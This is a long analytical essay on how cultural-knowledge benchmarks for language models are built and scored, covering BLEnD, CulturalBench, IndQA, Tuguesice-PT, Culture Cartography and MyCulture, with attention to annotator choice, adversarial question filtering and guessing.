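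A shared list of questions leaves out practices that have no counterpart elsewhere. The rule that keeps *salam tempel* out of BLEnD applies to every custom with its own name. A broader question can still elicit such a custom, but only if someone in one of the 16 places thought to write that question.

The loss grows with the number of countries. Suppose any given question has a 2% chance of being inapplicable in each country, and is removed if it is inapplicable in even one. Then 72% of the list remains with 16 countries and 51% with 33. The remaining questions would increasingly be about things that are much the same everywhere, or at least that everyone has a word for.

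This is a good reason to supplement a shared list of questions. A builder could keep the shared questions for comparing countries and add a local set for each country, without comparing scores across the local sets.

### Letting annotators fill the template

*Macaron* gives annotators more of the template to fill in. One of its 100 templates asks how many days after a death people in a given culture perform a ritual that the annotator chooses. An annotator from Java could choose *nyewu*, the commemoration on the thousandth day. BLEnD's rules would not allow a question to name this ritual.

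Two annotators per country shared the work. For each template, they wrote a question in English with one correct answer and three distractors, then translated it into their own language. The guidelines called for everyday knowledge rather than stereotypes or obscure trivia, and for distractors from the same culture. The last rule addresses a weakness in BLEnD, where a model can reject Chuseok as an American holiday just by knowing that it is Korean. For a question about *nyewu*, good distractors would be 40 and 100 days, when Javanese families hold other commemorations.

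Annotators have limited control over the questions, because the benchmark's creators chose the topics and the type of reasoning that each template requires. Some of these choices are odd for a cultural test. One template asks how many provinces are smaller than a given province, and another asks for the name of a leader's first child. Annotators could skip templates that didn't apply, but they seem to have done so very rarely. With 20 countries and 100 templates, the benchmark could have had 2,000 questions, and it has 1,977. Perhaps the templates do suit almost every culture, but annotators earned $9 for every ten templates they completed, which gave them a reason to complete templates that fit poorly.

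Giving annotators more freedom also weakens comparisons between countries. If the Egyptian annotator picks a famous ritual and the Japanese annotator picks an obscure one, a model will do better on Egypt even if it knows both countries equally well. The template fixes only the form of the question and the intended reasoning. Comparisons between English and the local language don't have this problem.

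In *Macaron*, one person supplies the initial gold answer, and three other local people then answer the question without seeing it. If the three disagree, the majority decides which answer to accept, and the builders flag the question for review. All three chose the same option for 90.9% of questions on average, ranging from 87.0% in South Africa to 94.8% in China. This looks much better than BLEnD's average of 3.16 votes out of five for the top answer, but people agree far more easily when they pick from four options than when they write their own answers. The check is good evidence that the answers are right, but it doesn't show that the other three would have thought the ritual worth asking about.

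### What five people can establish about a country

If 60% of a country would give answer A and 40% would give answer B, and a benchmark builder asks five people at random, most of the five will answer B 32% of the time. If the split is 80 to 20, this happens only 6% of the time. Five people can therefore identify a practice that nearly everyone shares, but when a country is more evenly divided, most of them will often give the minority answer. If one person in ten would give a certain answer, there is also a 59% chance that none of the five will give it.

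Accepting every answer in the short-answer version helps with the first problem, because A and B will usually both be on the list, but it doesn't help with answers that nobody gave.

These figures assume a random sample, which BLEnD didn't have. In the eight places where Myung and colleagues used a crowdsourcing platform, between 40 and 119 people shared the questions, so one person's habits affected only some of the answers. In the other eight, the same five people answered every question. The five Ethiopians were all men under 40, and four of them had a master's degree. The five annotators for Assam were all women, four of whom had a master's degree. If young, highly educated men in Ethiopia eat or spend their weekends differently from other Ethiopians, that difference will recur throughout the answers, and asking 500 questions won't average it out.

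Myung and colleagues say they don't claim to represent all the speakers of any language or region. They call the dataset a starting point and say the most immediate next step is to recruit more annotators from more parts of each country. Ousidhoum and colleagues equate cultures with places inside national borders to make annotation feasible, and acknowledge that anthropologists would use a broader definition.

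This is a reasonable reply for the benchmark's main finding, since the gap between the United States and Ethiopia is so wide that a different group of five Ethiopians would be very unlikely to close it. It is less convincing for small differences, such as GPT-4's 79.0% for Spain and 77.5% for Mexico, or for any single gold answer. More annotators would make these comparisons and the gold answers more reliable, provided they come from different backgrounds, since another five male graduates would mostly repeat the answers of the first five.

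## Having people write questions from their own culture

Benchmark builders can let people in each place write their own questions, to avoid ones that don't fit the culture, such as asking Ethiopians about indoor sports. The questions can then cover purely local customs, but they no longer allow the comparisons between countries that BLEnD makes. The builders still have to decide who knows a culture well enough to write about it, how to get the writers started, and who checks the questions.

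### From an experience to a question

*CulturalTeaming* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) had 46 students write multiple-choice questions while trying to make a language model fail, a form of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The students came from a university class in natural language processing, wrote the questions in one-hour workshops and earned course credit.

Each student began with a situation from their own life. To find one, they were told to consider what makes their culture so different from mainstream American culture and to think of moments of culture shock. One example was that interviewers in China often ask women about their marital status. The student then turned the situation into a question with one correct option and three that would fit another culture better. Some students wrote the question by hand, while others wrote a sentence or two and had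 a model produce the question. Drafting took about three minutes either way.

Next, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the question and showed how confident it was. The student could revise the wording and try again as often as they liked. The instructions listed common tricks, such as adding a "not", changing "often" to "sometimes", or including an option that is true in the United States. For example, a question about when Germans start drinking alcohol might offer 21 as a wrong answer. Students in the group with more help also got suggestions from GPT-4 for their particular question.

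Finally, the student recorded and explained the correct answer, and rated how common the situation is and how hard the question would be for people living in the culture.

The workshops produced 252 questions on 34 cultures, about a third of them on Chinese culture. The researchers reviewed each question's format and made sure it named a culture, but they relied on one student for the gold answer. One question asks what is common after a death in a Romanian community, and the answer is eating a special spongy cake. The student explained that this is *coliva*, rated the custom 4 out of 5 for how common it is, and thought any Romanian would find the question very easy. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose a viewing of the ashes. The question is good apart from the word "spongy", which a second Romanian would probably have corrected, since *coliva* is made of sweetened boiled wheat.

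The standard for expertise was low. Any student in the class could take part, and only 30 of the 46 had lived for at least a year in a country other than the United States, though people can also learn a culture from their families. The opening prompt also steered students towards whatever would surprise an American, much as #cultureshock did for CultureBank. Customs that are important in another culture but also exist in the United States were therefore less likely to come up.

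Students with more help from models made about seven more revisions and felt more creative. They also wrote more of the questions that nearly every model got wrong, although this comparison involved only 27 students. The extra help did not make the questions harder for the best models. GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 72.7% of the questions written with more help and 71.7% of the others, while the weaker Mistral Large correctly answered 52.5% and 62.8%.

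### CulturalBench and its scores

CulturalBench, the full benchmark that grew out of this work, has 1,696 questions on 45 regions, including Bangladesh, Zimbabwe and Peru. Unlike in the workshops, five independent annotators verify each question, though they can only reject bad questions and not add missing ones.

The benchmark has two versions. In the Easy version, a model picks one of four options. In the Hard version, it judges each option separately as true or false and gets credit only if all four judgments are right. Random guessing scores 25% on the Easy version and about 6% on the Hard version.

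People scored 92.4%. The verification probably helped, since it tends to remove questions that local people dispute. The models originally tested scored between 28.7% and 61.5% on the Hard version, but those figures are out of date. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has results for 30 models from October 2024, with GPT-4o in first place.

More recent scores come from researchers who used CulturalBench to test their own methods. *CAReDiO* (2025), a project on training models with cultural data, includes results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. *x1* (Ye, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of which language a model should reason in, includes results for DeepSeek-V3.2 and o4-mini-high, presumably on the Easy version.

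| Model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 89% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.8% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 89.2% | |
| o4-mini-high | 82.3% | |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scores are averages over 14 cultures from an earlier set of 1,227 questions, while Ye and colleagues used all 1,696. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so today's best scores may well be higher.

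Still, the table shows that the questions themselves were never very hard for a leading model. GPT-4o already scored about 89% on the Easy version in 2024, close to the human score. Most of the difficulty comes from the Hard version's format. If a model judges 88% of individual options correctly and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only about 60% of the time (0.88⁴ ≈ 0.60). The newer GPT-5.2 shows a similar drop on *CultureForest* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about cultural norms, where it fell from 92.4% on multiple choice to 53.3% when it had to judge options separately.

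Some of the remaining errors may also be due to the questions themselves. Models often do poorly when a question has several correct answers, such as which utensils Chinese people usually use. Chopsticks are certainly correct, but whether a spoon counts depends on what "usually" means.

### What selecting for model failure does

The argument for having people write questions to defeat a model is that they otherwise often write easy ones, and a benchmark that every model passes is useless. In CulturalTeaming, writers tried to defeat the model, but questions it answered correctly could stay. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 39.7% on the finished set.

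The revisions made the questions harder. Among students without the extra help, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, their opponent, fell from 48.9% to 37.5% over ten revisions. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy also fell, from 60.9% to 50.0%, even though none of the students were playing against it, so they weren't just exploiting weaknesses specific to one model.

It is less clear that they were finding gaps in cultural knowledge. Adding a "not" makes a question harder to read, but it doesn't test any more knowledge of India or Korea. Chiu and colleagues looked at questions that only GPT-4 Turbo answered correctly and found that many were difficult because of their structure or their subtly wrong options. One question, about what counts as vegetarian in India, lists three diets of varying strictness and has "all of the above" as the correct answer. A model could understand Indian vegetarianism and still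 pick the most familiar of the three diets.

A question about company dinners in Korea is better because it tests whether a model knows who owes respect to whom, which is what a cultural test should ask about. The correct answer is to look away from elders while drinking. Most models chose a tempting wrong option, which was to hold your glass with both hands when a younger person pours. That custom applies when the person pouring is older.

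Keeping only the questions that the opponent fails also raises the share of flawed questions. Suppose writers draft 1,000 questions, and 50 are flawed because the gold answer is wrong or a second option is also right. The opponent answers 80% of the sound questions correctly, but disagrees with the gold answer on 80% of the flawed ones. If the builder keeps only the questions where the opponent's answer differs from the gold answer, 190 sound questions and 40 flawed ones remain, so the flawed share rises from 5% to 17%.

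This gets worse as models improve. A model that answers 95% of the sound questions correctly leaves only about 48 of them alongside the same 40 flawed ones, so nearly half the benchmark is flawed. Checkers who catch four in five flawed questions would still leave a benchmark that is about 14% flawed. A builder who keeps only the questions a strong model gets wrong therefore needs much better checking than one who keeps every question.

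A related risk is that a writer who can't find a well-known custom that the model gets wrong may turn to one that hardly anybody follows. *MSQA* puts less visible historical, institutional and folkloric knowledge in a separate Hard tier, and says the tier isn't meant to indicate social importance. A builder could also use ratings like those in CulturalTeaming to drop any question whose writer calls the custom rare. The *coliva* question suggests that models, at least those from 2024, get some common customs wrong too.

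The model used as the opponent also gets an unfairly low score. Take again two models that can each correctly answer questions about 600 of a culture's 1,000 customs, with 400 in common. If the builder keeps only the 400 customs that model A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, though they did equally well on the full set. By contrast, a model has an advantage on a test it wrote. Chiu and colleagues suggest choosing the opponent at random from several models, mainly to make the questions harder for the strongest ones. This would also spread the disadvantage among those models, but models not used as opponents would still benefit.

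### Professional experts and a strict filter

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a benchmark that also relies on local writers and on questions that models fail to answer, but at greater expense. It has 2,278 questions in 12 languages on ten areas of Indian life, from architecture to sport. One of the languages is Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use in conversation.

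The 261 writers were experts in their subjects and native-level speakers of the language they wrote in. They include a Telugu actor and screenwriter with over 750 films, a chess grandmaster, and a professor of architecture who studies the temples of Odisha. They averaged about nine questions each, drawing on their own regions and specialities. OpenAI asked for difficult questions that require reasoning. For each question, the writer also supplied an English translation, an ideal answer and a rubric. The rubric lists weighted points that a good answer should include or avoid, and a model uses it to mark answers. Other experts reviewed the material, and the writers revised it until it was approved.

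OpenAI tested every question on GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5, and some also on GPT-5. It kept a question only if most of these models failed to give an acceptable answer. This rule is much stricter than the one in CulturalTeaming, where a student could simply move on.

OpenAI acknowledges that the filter makes GPT-5's relative performance hard to interpret and could disadvantage all OpenAI models compared with other companies' models. It also warns against comparing scores across languages, because the questions differ. It plans to use IndQA to track progress within a family of models.

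The filter complicates that use too. GPT-4o's score is artificially low because the questions were chosen partly for its failures, including unlucky ones. A successor would score somewhat higher even if it knew no more about India, because the questions weren't chosen for its failures. Comparisons between two models that came after the filter don't have this problem.

Parameter, a news site, reported that GPT-5 scored below 40%. That figure is from around the launch, so it's better read as a starting point than as a measure of what current models can do.

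Who writes the questions affects what the score means. A professor of temple architecture can write questions that no student would think of, and can mark a long answer with authority. But a question that only specialists can answer tests scholarship about India, and most Indians might fail it. CulturalBench's human score shows that ordinary people can answer its questions. A benchmark of expert questions needs a similar score before anyone can compare a model with a typical person in the culture.

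### Rules against clichés

António Branco and colleagues exclude specialist questions in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*. One of their 15 rules for writing questions is that anyone who grew up and went to school in the country should know the answer.

Their main objection is to generic questions about a nation, such as what young Spaniards usually drink in nightclubs. Any answer is a loose generalization, so people from the same country will give different ones. Worse, such questions encourage stereotypes, because the easiest thing to say about a whole nation is often what a tourist would say. They also object to reusing questions across countries, as BLEnD does, because this can lead to asking about the main Thanksgiving dish in China.

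The objection is partly justified, because BLEnD's annotators often disagreed, and five people who agree may only be repeating a cliché. But Branco and colleagues don't measure how many of BLEnD's answers are stereotypes. Nearly every custom is also a generalization with exceptions, such as "Elders give children money at Eid", so a benchmark that excluded generalizations would have to leave out most of everyday life.

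Here are some of their rules, with their examples of questions for a Portuguese benchmark:

| Rule | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Only one possible answer | Main public transport in big cities | Year of the republican revolution |
| Common knowledge among Portuguese people | Founder of a newspaper | First king |
| At least three years old | Current prime minister | Prime minister during the pandemic |
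| No mention of Portugal | The "Venice of Portugal" | Year of the republican revolution |
| Ideally, ChatGPT gets it wrong | Athlete known as the "black panther" | Year of the first elections after the dictatorship |

Nine undergraduates aged 19 to 25 wrote the questions for Tuguesice-PT. They had a trial round and regular meetings, but Branco and colleagues wanted an insider's view of culture, so they did not define it for them. A separate team removed duplicates and questions that broke the rules, leaving 327. Branco and colleagues share the benchmark only on request, to keep it out of training data.

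The accepted examples about kings, revolutions and election years are a little disappointing, because Branco and colleagues criticize other benchmarks for just this sort of encyclopedic fact. Requiring a single factual answer pushes writers towards such facts, though less encyclopedic questions can also meet the requirement. Another accepted question is about the capital of stone soup, and a question about what Indonesians call the money given at Eid would probably pass too.

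To test their approach, they compared Tuguesice-PT with 232 questions they adapted from BLEnD. Each model answered both sets twice, once with no context and once after being told to assume a Portuguese setting. Gervásio is a version of Llama with extra training in Portuguese.

| Model | Tuguesice-PT | With instruction | BLEnD questions | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8% | 77.7% | 55.2% | 54.7% |
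| Gervásio 70B | 39.8% | 60.9% | 51.7% | 53.5% |
| Llama 70B | 25.7% | 63.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |

Without the instruction, Gervásio beats Llama by 14 points on Tuguesice-PT but by only 2 on the BLEnD questions. Branco and colleagues conclude that their rules make it easier to tell a model specialized in Portuguese culture from one that isn't.

The second column suggests instead that Tuguesice-PT without the instruction mainly tests whether a model assumes that someone writing in European Portuguese is asking about Portugal. Once the models are told that the questions are about Portugal, Llama does slightly better than Gervásio, and Gemini more than doubles its score, so Gemini knew most of what it had seemed not to know. The rule that ChatGPT should ideally fail may also have been easy to satisfy because ChatGPT did not assume the questions were about Portugal.

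Branco and colleagues regard naming the country as help a model shouldn't need, because people in Lisbon don't add "in Portugal" when they talk to a chatbot. That's true, and a model that answers them with Brazilian dates doesn't help them. But another of the 15 rules forbids questions whose answer depends on missing context, and the year of "the republican revolution" depends on the country. A careful model might ask which country the user means, and the benchmark would mark that response wrong.

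## Letting the annotator and the model choose questions together

Students in CulturalTeaming chose their own topics, and the model they played against only answered. In mixed-initiative annotation, the annotator and the model both propose and revise questions. Ziems and colleagues call their version Culture Cartography, and use it to find knowledge that is salient to a group and that models lack. The model's uncertainty helps identify gaps in its knowledge, and the annotator decides what is worth asking.

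Few researchers work this way. Chakraborty and colleagues found only 13 papers that propose a system with a human in the loop, and *Culture Cartography* is one of them.

### How the tool works

The tool, Culture Explorer, shows the annotator a tree of questions and answers that grows as she works. It ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already old when the study came out in 2025.

Each tree starts from a seed topic, such as gifts or weddings, which the annotator can change. The model then writes up to five questions about it, each beginning with "List". She can edit, regenerate or delete any of them, or write her own. When she is happy with a question, the model suggests up to five answers, which she can change in the same ways. Any answer can then become the subject of another round of questions, and the model takes her edits into account when it writes them.

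To find weak spots, the tool puts a second question to the same model about each suggested answer: "Does this answer the question correctly?" The model can reply only "True" or "False", and the tool treats the probability of "True" as its confidence. It highlights an answer as uncertain if

P(True) ≤ 0.4.

A training video advises annotators to start with the highlighted answers and to go deeper into the tree if the model seems confident about everything near the top.

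Ziems and colleagues describe the model as proposing questions that it can't answer with confidence, but the prompt only asks for important, specific questions about the topic and doesn't mention difficulty. Warnings about low confidence appear later, with the answers, and the annotator decides whether to follow them. If the model gives five correct answers about funerals with high confidence but never learned a sixth, the annotator gets no warning that one is missing.

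Annotators earned $20 an hour, plus a bonus based on edit distance, roughly the number of characters they added, removed or replaced. The bonus discourages them from simply accepting the model's suggestions, but it also pays more for longer answers, regardless of how important the custom is.

### From Christmas to Eid

In the example of the Javanese annotator, the seed topic is gifts, and the model generates a question about customs around giving Christmas gifts in Indonesian culture. She replaces "Christmas" with "Idul Fitri", the Indonesian name for Eid al-Fitr, and "Indonesian" with "Javanese". The tree under that question is then about Eid in Java. Its answers include *salam tempel* (the new banknotes in envelopes) and *parcel Lebaran* (hampers of biscuits, syrup or cakes that families and neighbours exchange).

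The annotator can continue from any answer. Another branch of the example mentions *hantaran*, the gift parcels at Indonesian weddings, which professional services now often prepare. The model's follow-up questions are about how people made the parcels before such services became common, and on what other occasions they might give them.

The edit fixes a badly chosen question, but it doesn't by itself reveal a gap in the model's knowledge, because a model may well suggest the envelopes without help once the question is about Eid. The experiment counted only answers that annotators had written from scratch as jointly built data.

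### The experiment

Ziems and colleagues hired 19 Indonesians and nine Nigerians through Upwork, a platform for freelancers. The Indonesians worked in Indonesian and the Nigerians in English. Each annotator first did one to five practice rounds of 15 minutes, with personal feedback from one of the researchers. The same people then contributed to three sets of data:

- **Synthetic data.** A model answered fixed questions about norms of behaviour, and annotators scored its top four answers from 0 to 3. The researchers compared the answers to each question in pairs and, where the scores differed significantly, kept the better one.
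- **Traditional annotation.** Annotators read the same fixed questions and the model's answers, then added up to four answers of their own. This produced 1,081 answers for Indonesia and 944 for Nigeria.
- **Jointly built data.** Annotators worked freely in Culture Explorer and wrote 586 new answers for Indonesia and 521 for Nigeria.

The traditional set is a tougher comparison than it sounds, because the researchers encouraged annotators to give examples from their most local culture that AI wouldn't already know. BLEnD's annotators were never asked for such examples.

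To test a model, the researchers had it list answers to each question, ten at a time, until it had given *K* of them. They then calculated its recall:

R@*K* = (gold answers that appear among the model's *K* answers) ÷ (all gold answers)

They set *K* at 100 because scores on the synthetic data had levelled off by then. The LLM judge, GPT-4o, decided for each gold answer whether any part of the model's list contained the same information.

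If annotators named four coming-of-age rituals and the model's list of 100 includes three of them, its recall is 0.75. The other 97 entries don't affect the score, even if the model made them up. Recall therefore measures whether a model can produce a fact at all, which is generous because few people who ask a chatbot about a custom will read a hundred answers.

| Model | Indonesia: synthetic | Traditional | Joint | Nigeria: synthetic | Traditional | Joint |
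|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Llama 4 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| o3-mini | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

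Every model scored lower on the jointly built data than on the traditional data, except Mixtral in Nigeria, where its two scores were equal. The difference was statistically significant in both Indonesia and Nigeria for DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o, Llama 4 and o3-mini. R1, the strongest model, scored 6 points lower in Indonesia and 10 points lower in Nigeria, which are fairly small effects (0.17 and 0.29 standard deviations).

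Ziems and colleagues also write that other models scored up to 42% lower on the jointly built data than on the traditional data. The largest such gap in their results is 21 points, for Qwen2-72B in Indonesia. There is a 42-point gap, but it is between Mixtral's scores on the synthetic data and the jointly built data.

One of the researchers checked the judge on 75 Nigerian examples and agreed with it on 64 of them (85%). If the judge errs equally often on both sets, its mistakes shrink the gap rather than create it, even though the 15% error rate is larger than the 6-point gap. The check didn't cover the Indonesian answers, on which the smaller of R1's two gaps depends.

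### Why the joint answers were harder

The result fits the idea that people and models find more gaps when they choose questions together, but the two sets also differ in ways besides who chose the questions.

The fixed questions were all about norms of behaviour, while annotators in Culture Explorer could write about anything, including regional embroidery. If models answer questions about etiquette better than questions about crafts, the choice of topics alone would produce a gap.

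The experiment also had no group of annotators who chose their own questions without a model, so it can't show whether the model's warnings helped or whether people write harder material when they are free to pick the subject. Giving some annotators a blank document and the same bonus would have largely answered this.

Some answers may also have been missing because the questions were broad. Running GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest model, on all the data would have cost about $9,900, so Ziems and colleagues tried it on only 50 questions where GPT-4o had missed at least one gold answer, and added hints. One question was about coming-of-age rituals, and the missing answer was *Otu-Odu*, an initiation for Igbo women. The hint narrowed the question to initiation rituals for women in Igbo culture.

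With such hints, GPT-4.5 recalled 72% of the gold answers for Indonesia and 48% for Nigeria. Assuming that it would also recall everything GPT-4o had, the researchers estimated its recall on the full data:

Indonesia: 0.66 + (0.34 × 0.72) ≈ 0.90

Nigeria: 0.70 + (0.30 × 0.48) ≈ 0.84

They reasonably present these figures as optimistic upper limits and point out that even GPT-4.5 wouldn't get everything. But Nigeria has over 500 indigenous languages, and a list of 100 coming-of-age rituals could easily leave out one that the model would describe if asked about Igbo women. Since GPT-4.5 was a stronger model and also had hints, the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the narrower questions.

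### Are the answers on the web?

None of the three data sets came from web pages, so the experiment doesn't directly compare joint annotation with web extraction. The claim that joint annotation does better rests on a separate test in which GPT-4o could search the web. Its recall on the jointly built data fell from 65.9% to 61.9% for Indonesia, which isn't a significant change, and from 69.7% to 54.8% for Nigeria, a significant drop. Ziems and colleagues conclude that the data is "Google-proof", meaning hard to find on the public web.

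The 15-point drop for Nigeria is a reason to doubt this conclusion. If the facts were simply missing from the web, searching should have made little difference, so the drop suggests that searching changed how the model answered. The researchers suspect that searching narrowed the model's focus to better-known customs. A model that builds its list from a few search results will leave out many facts, even if other pages contain them.

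At least one of the "missing" facts is easy to find online. Ziems and colleagues give *baseprah* as an example of something R1 didn't know. It is a communal meal in Borneo at which people of different social status eat together in a spirit of *gotong royong*, or mutual cooperation. The more usual spelling is *saprahan*. Rianawati's *Saprahan* (2019), a long article in English, describes the meal and its link to mutual cooperation. *Pemkot Pontianak gelar Festival Saprahan meriahkan HUT ke-246*, a report by the news agency Antara, covers a yearly festival devoted to the meal in the city of Pontianak. One example doesn't show how much of the data is online, but anyone could check the rest by searching for each gold answer by name.

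The researchers also contrast their data with BLEnD and CulturalBench, which they say search nearly solves. GPT-4o with search scored 91.3% on BLEnD's Indonesian questions and 95.5% on CulturalBench's Nigerian ones, though only 76.8% and 84.6% on the other country's questions in each benchmark. There are three problems with this comparison:

- They give no scores for GPT-4o without search on these benchmarks, so the contribution of search is unknown.
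- Neither benchmark was extracted from the web.
- Picking an option is much easier than listing everything an annotator might have thought of.

*Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025) found that web search significantly improved models' scores on multiple-choice tests of cultural knowledge, but didn't improve human evaluators' ratings of how familiar the models seemed with a culture. The answer format could explain much of this difference. A fairer test would be to take a few hundred customs from web pages, ask about them with the same "List" questions, and measure recall with and without search.

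### Training on the answers

Ziems and colleagues also used the data to train two small models. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains a model to produce the preferred answers, and an optional second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers to teach it to favour the better one. The researchers then tested the models on BLEnD and CulturalBench, which other people built. If the training improves results on those benchmarks, the data presumably contains the kind of cultural knowledge they test.

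These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent:

| Training data | BLEnD, Nigeria | BLEnD, Indonesia | CulturalBench, Nigeria | CulturalBench, Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 66.5 | 50.0 | 46.2 |
| Traditional, SFT | 55.8 | 68.7 | 59.1 | 53.8 |
| Traditional, SFT and DPO | 59.3 | 73.2 | 50.0 | 65.4 |
| Joint, SFT | 57.9 | 69.1 | 68.2 | 61.5 |
| Joint, SFT and DPO | 62.5 | 73.6 | 63.6 | 65.4 |

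The abstract highlights a gain of up to 19.2%, which is the rise from 46.2% to 65.4% on CulturalBench's Indonesian questions. There are only 26 of these, so the model got five more right. Training on the traditional data led to the same score. The 18.2-point gain for Nigeria is four more correct answers out of 22.

BLEnD provides better evidence because it has far more items. Joint data beat traditional data by 3.2 points for Nigeria, but by only 0.4 for Indonesia. Even the Nigerian result is less certain than its 16,400 test items suggest, since those items come from at most 500 questions.

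It is also unclear what Llama learned from the training. BLEnD's Nigerian answers come from the north of the country, but six of the nine Nigerian annotators listed their ethnicity as Yoruba or a Yoruba subgroup, from the southwest, and none as Hausa or Fulani, the largest groups in the north. Llama may have learned things that are true across Nigeria, or it may have become better at answering this kind of question. The second model, Qwen2-7B, improved by one question on each CulturalBench set and by 0.6 points on BLEnD's Nigerian items, but got slightly worse on the Indonesian ones.

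### Does anyone else care about the answers?

Culture Cartography is supposed to find customs that matter to the group, but an answer that no model can give may just describe something that one family does. The training video told annotators that a good question concerns something the community cherishes, but it also encouraged them to look for subjects that AI lacks information about. It recommended one topic, a Gayo tradition called Dutarikh, partly because an outsider would struggle to learn about it and a web search turned up very little. An annotator who hears this advice and earns a bonus for new text could easily end up choosing obscure topics.

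Ziems and colleagues argue that R1's gaps are more than trivia. They had GPT-4o sort the missing knowledge into themes, and "Community Engagement" covered 79.2% of it for Nigeria and 31.4% for Indonesia. Other themes included "Cultural Preservation" and "Cultural Traditions". These labels are so broad that they would fit almost any custom, and the researchers don't say how often they fit the customs R1 did recall.

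Good outside evidence supports the salience of *baseprah*. Pontianak holds a festival for it every year, and Antara quotes the mayor as saying that the education and culture ministry has recognized the meal as intangible heritage. According to Rianawati, however, the custom is fading as families hire caterers. The mayor also says that people sit together without distinction, except for respected elders, officials and whoever leads the meal, a detail that a second informant might have added to the gold answer.

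The other 1,106 answers have no such support. Groups of annotators rated the model's answers for relevance and personal applicability, with moderate agreement, but Ziems and colleagues report no ratings of the answers people wrote.

One person's answer is an unreliable guide to what even their own region shares. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) put 611 questions about everyday life to five people in each of five regions of India. They accepted an answer for a region only if at least four of the five gave it. Of the 3,055 combinations of question and region, 1,630 (53%) had an accepted answer. All five regions had an accepted answer for 132 questions, but it was the same in every region for only 52 of them.

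The same rule would be too strict for Culture Explorer. Its questions call for lists, so five people could name five different wedding customs and all be right. It would make more sense to show each answer to other people from the same group and ask whether they recognize the custom and whether it matters to them. With five raters for each of the 1,107 answers and half a minute per rating, this would take about 46 hours and cost around $920 at the study's hourly rate. Finding the raters would be harder, since some groups, such as the Dayak and the Sasak, had only one annotator.

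*Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) applies a more formal method, cultural consensus theory, to the World Values Survey. This statistical approach estimates whether people's answers reflect one shared set of beliefs. It compares answers to a common set of questions, so it wouldn't work on trees in which each annotator follows her own path, but it could work on a follow-up questionnaire made from those trees. The Indonesian replies in *Cultural Authenticity* are another point of comparison.

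### The pull of the model's suggestions

Suggestions can influence people who are free to reject them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Those who saw a model's suggested labels often adopted them, which significantly changed the overall distribution of labels. They felt more confident but didn't work any faster. Models scored higher when the researchers graded them against these labels.

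Writing can shift in the same way. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) found, in an experiment with 118 people in India and the United States, that AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

This effect can't explain why models did worse on the jointly built data, because copying a model's ideas should make a test easier for models. It could still narrow the range of topics. The Javanese annotator noticed that a question about Christmas didn't suit her, but she has less reason to think of a better question when the suggested one suits her moderately well. The training video tells annotators to be critical because they know their culture better than AI does. This advice is sensible, but nobody has tested whether it is enough. A simple extra precaution would be to ask annotators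 to write down a few topics of their own before they see any suggestions.

### Would newer models do better?

No one seems to have repeated the experiment with other annotators or with the models of 2026. R1 already recalled 85% and 82% of the jointly built answers, so today's best models would probably miss fewer. Ziems and colleagues have released the data, so a newer model may have seen the answers in training. A convincing replication would need new annotators and new trees, preferably with a current model making the suggestions.

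Newer models still struggle with local detail. Madhusudan and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on customs in particular regions of India. The models gave fully correct answers only 13% to 21% of the time, though most of their other answers were partly right. The marking was strict because each reply had to match the region's agreed answer, whereas Culture Cartography gives a model 100 attempts. The results suggest that regional customs are still a good place to look for gaps, but they don't show how many gaps Culture Explorer would find.

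## Choosing the answer format and the scoring rule

A model that has never learned what Indonesian elders give children at Eid can still guess "new banknotes" from a list of four options. Guessing is much less likely to work if the model has to write the answer itself, but a marking program may then reject "cash" because the stored answer is "money". Benchmark builders have to decide which error is worse, and their choice can change a model's score by 30 points or more.

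### What blind guessing earns

With four options and one correct answer, a model that guesses at random scores 25% on average. If it knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

score = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4

A model that guesses at random among four options whenever it can't work out the answer will score about 40% if it can answer only 20% of the questions, and about 94% if it can answer 92%. Guessing therefore inflates low scores much more than high ones.

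Hew, Low and colleagues (2025), in *MyCulture*, tried to make guessing harder. They wrote 1,326 questions about Malaysia, in Malay, and put each in two forms. One question gives four statements about traditional food, two of them true. In the closed form, the model picks one of four ready-made combinations, such as "I and III". In the other form, it must name every correct statement itself. Each statement is either in the answer or not, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible answers. The empty answer doesn't count, so the chance of guessing correctly is

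1 ÷ (2⁴ − 1) = 1/15 ≈ 6.7%

This is almost the same as in CulturalBench's Hard version, where it is 1 in 16.

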